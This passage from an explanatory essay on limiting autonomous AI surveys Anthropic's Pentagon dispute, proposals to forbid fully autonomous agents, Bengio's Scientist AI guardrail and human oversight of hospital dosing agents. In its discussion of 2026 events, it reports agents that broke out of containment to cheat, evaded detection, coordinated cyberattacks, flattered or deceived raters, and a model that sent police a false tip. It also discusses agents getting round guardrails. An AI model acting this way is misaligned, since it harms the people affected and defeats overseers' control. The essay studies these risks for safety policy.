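AI companies can also refuse to let militaries use their products for certain purposes. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and the military was using its model Claude on classified networks. In February 2026 the company refused to drop its conditions that the Pentagon not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and did not accept that a supplier should set limits on military operations.

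Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that the best AI systems were not yet reliable enough to control them. Anthropic was not asking for a permanent ban, so he disagreed with the Pentagon mainly about who should judge when the technology was ready.

President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies whose products might let an enemy sabotage American systems. In August a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The Next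 Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that on 13 October the company asked for a new hearing.

One company's refusal delays an army only if rival companies refuse too. Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said the agreement ruled out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the clause it published applies only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, and Directive 3000.09 often doesn't require it. In 2018, after employee protests, Google gave up a Pentagon contract for analysing drone video and promised not to build AI for weapons. Other companies took over the work, and Google dropped the promise in 2025.

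Small drones don't need a model like Claude. Dozens of companies, or a capable army, could write software like the Russian V2U's. Refusals by the leading AI companies would matter more for systems that plan operations or recommend targets, where the best models have a large advantage. Chinese makers of drone parts have much more power over the number of drones than these companies do, but they answer to a government that abstained in the October vote.

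The appeals court's reasoning could also discourage other companies. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. But a supplier needs some of that influence to enforce limits on how an army uses its software, so a company that can enforce its limits may now look too dangerous to buy from.

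## The proposal not to build fully autonomous AI agents

Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would leave companies free to build AI agents that run businesses, laboratories and computer networks. Some researchers think nobody should build the most autonomous of these agents, regardless of who would use them. They disagree about how much autonomy to allow, and therefore about how much everyone would have to give up.

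### Joy's call for relinquishment

The idea is older than today's AI. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the case in a magazine essay, *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He worried about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, which engineers matter at the scale of molecules. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a robot or microbe that copies itself can keep spreading. These technologies also wouldn't need rare materials or large factories, so a small group with the right knowledge could cause mass destruction.

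Joy thought defences would take too long to build and would be at least as dangerous as what they were meant to stop. The only realistic alternative he saw was relinquishment, which meant not developing the most dangerous technologies and "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

Joy's main precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which President Nixon announced in 1969 without waiting for other countries. Such weapons are hard to invent but easy to copy, so American research might have helped terrorists. The same reasoning applies to AI, because training a leading model is very expensive and copying a stolen one costs almost nothing. But the United States already had nuclear weapons and lost little by giving up biological ones, whereas companies expect to earn a great deal from AI agents. Joy foresaw this difficulty and wrote that checking whether businesses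 had given up a commercial technology would require inspections on an unprecedented scale.

The essay also quotes a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. In it, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until society becomes so complex that turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". Joy called Kaczynski criminally insane but thought the argument needed an answer. Nobody in this scenario ever decides to hand over power, so it is hard to say what people should have relinquished, or when.

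*Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, a reply published in May 2000, called Joy's proposal unrealistic. Governments have not relinquished any of the three fields, and no disaster of the kind Joy feared has followed. This is some evidence against him, though he did not expect sufficiently powerful machines until about 2030.

### Five levels of agent

In February 2025, four researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, applied a similar idea to AI agents. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks agents by how much of a program the AI model controls. The five levels are below, with examples from a hospital that uses AI to help with drug orders.

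| Level | What the model controls | What people still control | Hospital example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple processor | Only the text it produces | Everything the program does | Summarises a patient's drug chart for a doctor |
| Router | Which path the program takes | What happens on each path | Sends an order to the routine queue or to a pharmacist |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what inputs | Which functions are available | Chooses a drug and dose and fills in an order |
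| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when, and whether to continue | Which functions exist | Reads blood tests and adjusts doses all night |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code that it writes and runs | Only limits set in advance, if there are any | Writes a program to buy from a new supplier when stocks run low |

The researchers examined 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, and asked how more autonomy would affect each. Some benefits grow, because a more autonomous agent can help with more tasks. But errors can also compound. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes a 50-step task without a mistake only about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). Someone who checked every step might catch the mistakes, but people use agents largely to avoid that work.

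Mitchell and colleagues worry most about safety, because failures can kill people, expose private data or let attackers in. Actions that are safe separately may be dangerous together. For example, an agent might stop a patient's blood thinner before surgery and then postpone the surgery for a more urgent case, which could leave the patient at risk of a clot for days. An agent that uses the same screens and buttons as the staff might also do harm without setting off any alarm.

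The proposal applies to systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". At the four lower levels of autonomy, developers control the code and can, for instance, block messages to outsiders. An agent that writes new code might create a way to send them that nobody thought to block.

Their argument explains well why risk tends to rise with autonomy, but it doesn't measure how fast, so it can't show that the risk becomes unacceptable at the fifth level and not at the fourth. Writing code is also an imperfect sign of danger. Claude needed only a web form to send the Philadelphia police a false murder tip, and a dosing agent could order a fatal overdose without writing any code.

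### Agents that choose their own goals

In July 2025, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden defined full autonomy differently in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*. They use three levels: a system can achieve the objectives it is given, adapt to changes around it, or develop objectives of its own. They call an AI fully autonomous if it develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. A hospital agent told to keep patients supplied with drugs would be fully autonomous by this definition if it decided, unsupervised, to reduce the hospital's spending instead.

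Mitchell and colleagues mostly describe what can go wrong as users give up control. Adewumi and colleagues put more weight on the values an AI may learn. Seven of their 12 arguments concern problems such as deception, prejudice copied from human data, and reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. They also want to keep human overseers even where full automation would be profitable, partly to protect jobs. They reject any time limit on their position, because some of their reasons would still apply to much better AI.

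Some of the evidence for the proposal is weak. The paper cites a count of AI incidents reported in the press that stayed below 100 for seven years and then rose above 600 after ChatGPT appeared. Much of that rise could have come from more people using AI and more journalists writing about it. The paper also claims that autonomous weapons able to adapt to their surroundings are enough to threaten humanity's existence, which is very doubtful given how many drones it would take to kill everyone.

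Their definition also leaves a large gap. It allows an AI to choose its own goals if the AI has responsible oversight, but they leave developers and others in each field to decide what that oversight requires.

### An AI that predicts and does not act

Bengio wrote in 2023 that the safest AI he could imagine would have no agency at all. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain how to build such an AI, which they call Scientist AI. They think an AI is dangerous as an agent only if it has intelligence, goals, and ways to affect the world. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and would affect the world only by answering questions.

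Scientist AI would have two parts. A world model would propose theories to explain the available data, and an inference machine would use those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. The system would give more weight to theories that were simple and fitted the data well. Suppose two theories about a drug are equally good, but one gives a patient a 20% chance of a dangerous reaction and the other gives none. Scientist AI would put the chance at 10%. A system that relied only on the second theory would wrongly report no danger.

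Ordinary language models learn to imitate what people write, including what they write when they are lying or want power. Scientist AI would treat a sentence such as "this drug is safe" as evidence that somebody wrote it. It would estimate separately whether the sentence was true, because the writer might be mistaken or might be selling the drug.

The designers also want to keep the AI from learning to influence events. An AI rewarded for accurate forecasts might learn to make the world easier to predict, for instance by forecasting a bank run that its own forecast would cause. Scientist AI would therefore learn from a fixed set of data, with no reward for what happens after it answers, and would keep no memory between questions. Users could also ask it about an imaginary world in which nobody reads its answer.

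Bengio and colleagues propose using Scientist AI to suggest theories and experiments to human scientists, help researchers design safer superintelligence, and act as a guardrail for agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that each action an agent proposes would cause harm, and block the action if that chance was above a limit. It would have to be at least as capable as the agent, or the agent might find a way round it. *AI Safety* (2026) adds that such a predictor should be only one part of a system that also has independent checks and operational controls.

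Scientist AI is still mainly a research plan. Bengio launched a nonprofit called LawZero in June 2025 to build it, with $40 million from donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026).

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest argument so far that the design would be safe. To hide a serious plan from the guardrail, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Very few of the predictors that training could produce would do this by accident, and training would not reward it. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, and let C be the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is then at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000,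 that probability would be at most one in a million.

Nobody has measured C or R, so the real limit could be much higher. Bengio and colleagues also describe what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but they don't give a finished method for doing it. The result doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse, or agents that people build on top of the predictor.

### Turning the predictor into an agent

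Someone could write a short program that turns Scientist AI into an agent. The program would repeatedly query Scientist AI for what a capable agent would do next to achieve a given goal, carry out the answer, and add the result to the next query. Scientist AI would still be a predictor without goals or memory, but the whole system would have both.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using another copy of Scientist AI to block dangerous questions and answers, along with tight security and laws. These measures could stop an ordinary customer, but would not stop a thief who copied the model and removed the guardrail, or a government that owned the model and wanted an agent. Scientist AI therefore protects better against agency that emerges by accident than against agency that someone creates deliberately.

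### What each proposal would forbid

Other proposals would permit many autonomous systems and forbid only very capable ones. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes to "close the gates" to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. It defines AGI as AI that combines high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. An AI with only one or two of these could still be a controllable tool.

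In October 2025 Aguirre's Future of Life Institute published a statement aimed only at superintelligence. *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* would keep the ban until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports that the signatories worry about systems that could outthink people at nearly every cognitive task. More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, according to *AI Safety Newsletter 65* from the Center for AI Safety.

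The proposals would treat three versions of the hospital's agent very differently. Two are narrow programs that cover only drugs and doses, and the third uses a highly capable general model.

| Proposal | Narrow agent limited to the hospital's functions | Narrow agent that writes and runs its own code | General agent limited to the hospital's functions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Permitted | Forbidden, unless the code stays within limits set in advance | Permitted |
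| Adewumi and colleagues | Permitted with responsible oversight | Permitted with responsible oversight | Permitted with responsible oversight |
| Bengio and colleagues | Possibly safe, preferably with a guardrail | Possibly safe with a guardrail and few ways to act | Better not built, but with a guardrail if it is |
| Aguirre | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden if it is highly autonomous |
| Superintelligence statement | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted unless superintelligent |

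All five would permit software that summarises charts, sorts orders or drafts an order for a doctor to sign, unless the AI behind it was of a forbidden kind. Mitchell and colleagues' proposal would also permit an agent to order drugs all night without anyone approving the orders, as long as it used only functions that people had written. They prefer more human control than that, but their prohibition doesn't require it.

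Aguirre's line better targets a risk to the species. A narrow dosing program could not take over a country even if it wrote its own code, while a very capable general agent might escape the hospital's system. The difference matters less for patients. If 1,000 hospitals used the same narrow agent and a faulty update caused ten fatal overdoses in each, 10,000 people would die. That would be a terrible accident, but only a hundredth the size of a global catastrophe. Ordinary medical regulation could do more to prevent it than a ban on AGI.

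### What people would give up

Supporters of full autonomy argue that it could make up for human error and irrationality, and that AGI could help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over AGI, and say they found no clear benefit in full autonomy. That claim is hard to reconcile with their own finding that agents can help with more tasks as they become more autonomous. *Keep the Future Human* argues that people can get almost everything they want from AI tools without AGI.

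Science is the best example for people who want to do without AI agents. AlphaFold, an AI program that predicts the shapes of proteins, transformed part of biology without taking any actions. Bengio and colleagues think Scientist AI could also plan research by estimating which experiment would best distinguish between competing theories, and people could then run that experiment.

A laboratory can usually wait a day for someone to approve an experiment, but a patient who gets worse at 3 a.m. may need treatment before a busy doctor can approve it. Adewumi and colleagues say that full automation would leave people feeling redundant, in reply to the complaint that people slow things down. That is a real harm, but a weak reason to make a patient wait for an antibiotic. A better answer is to let narrow agents handle urgent cases within strict limits on drugs and doses.

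Bengio and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, under which people should examine a risk carefully before taking it if the harm could be extreme and its probability is unknown. Critics can reply that caution can also do unknown harm, such as by delaying a cure for ten years. Extinction would be worse than such a delay because it would be permanent.

### Rivals who keep building

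The same pressures that push companies and countries to hand decisions to machines would make it hard for any one of them to give up agents on its own. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about ten quadrillion dollars, and argue that competition favours ever more autonomous systems. They think only global coordination can solve this problem, and that coordination would be easier if countries could get most of AI's benefits safely.

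*Keep the Future Human* argues that limits would take less international cooperation than people might think. One reason to agree is that an agent nobody can control would endanger the country that built it, and an uncontrollable superintelligence may destroy that country. Countries would therefore have less incentive to break these limits than to break a weapons ban, where cheating may bring an advantage.

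How far this deters a government depends on how likely it thinks losing control is. Suppose it values winning the race at 10 and losing control at −100, and expects its rivals not to build superintelligence. If p is its estimated chance of losing control, it expects to gain from building when 10(1 − p) is greater than 100p, or when p is below about 9%. Two governments with the same values could therefore make opposite choices if one estimates the risk at 5% and the other at 20%. Holding back also protects a government much less if it expects a rival to build superintelligence anyway. Evidence of the danger that governments agree on might therefore help cooperation as much as inspections would.

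Bengio now wants controls similar to those on nuclear weapons, according to BNN Bloomberg's *'We're losing control,' Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026). Joy had already pointed out that nuclear weapons were easier to control because their military and commercial uses were reasonably separate and inspectors could detect the radioactivity from tests. Training a new agent produces no similar signal for inspectors to detect, though a very large data centre is hard to hide.

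Individual researchers can also refuse. Joy wanted scientists to adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and to speak out when necessary, even if they suffered for it. Bengio's *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026) appealed to the people who build the leading models, some of whom he had trained. He admitted that he had long played down colleagues' warnings because he loved his work and couldn't face the idea that it might do harm. If only the most worried employees leave, however, the companies will keep building models with fewer people inside who might object.

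### Agents already at work

When Mitchell and colleagues wrote their paper, companies had only recently begun to sell AI agents. By late 2026 agents were widely used and wrote much of the leading AI companies' software, so a ban would take away tools people already relied on.

How many agents the proposal would affect depends on what counts as a predefined constraint. A coding agent in a sealed test environment runs new code but stays within limits that people have set. The Claude models that reached real computer systems in July were supposed to be in such an environment, but someone had misconfigured it. Whether a model counts as fully autonomous can therefore depend on how its users set it up, so a regulator would have to inspect each installation.

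*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) replies to Mitchell and colleagues. It accepts that their concerns are genuine, but argues that after so much progress and investment, the question is no longer whether to build agents. It proposes that each agent should act only within the authority its user has delegated, prove its identity, and have a legal duty to serve that user's interests. Heavy investment does show that agents are coming, but it doesn't show that they are safe. Still, an agent restricted in this way is close to the semi-autonomous kind that Mitchell and colleagues would accept, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

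Events in 2026 have also strengthened the case for caution. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), describes agents that broke out of containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection, and worked together towards goals nobody had given them, including cyberattacks. He suggests that models first pick up human goals from the text they imitate. Developers then reward them for completing tasks and for pleasing human raters, whom the models can flatter or deceive. These are hypotheses, as he says, but they would explain why the same kinds of misbehaviour keep appearing. If he is right, more capable agents will misbehave more seriously unless developers change how they train them.

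### When approval becomes a formality

Keeping a person in charge of an agent helps only if that person checks what it does. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people are more likely to trust a system wrongly if it is usually right. Adewumi and colleagues list blind trust among their reasons for requiring human oversight, but such trust also makes the oversight less useful.

Hospitals have long had a version of this problem. When doctors order drugs by computer, the software often warns them about allergies, high doses or dangerous combinations. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of these alerts. Many were unimportant, so overriding them was often sensible, but a busy doctor can easily dismiss an important one out of habit.

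Suppose an agent proposes 3,000 drug orders a day and 30 of them are wrong. If pharmacists spend 30 seconds checking each order, they need 25 hours of staff time a day. If they catch half of the errors at that speed, 15 wrong orders still reach patients each day.

Now suppose a guardrail like Scientist AI flags the 150 riskiest orders, including 27 of the 30 wrong ones. In the same 25 hours, the pharmacists can spend ten minutes on each. If they catch 25 of the 27 errors, only five wrong orders reach patients: the two they miss and the three the guardrail didn't flag.

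The guardrail makes human approval more useful by reducing the number of orders that need it. But nobody looks at the other 2,850 orders, so the hospital now depends on the guardrail to detect new kinds of mistakes by the agent. Pharmacists could also check a random sample of those orders.

The hospital could also add deliberately wrong orders to the pharmacists' queue, with a safeguard to stop them from reaching patients, and count how many the pharmacists catch. Airports test security staff in a similar way by adding fake weapons to the X-ray images they watch. If the pharmacists miss most of the planted errors, the hospital should treat the agent as unsupervised, even if a person has signed every order.
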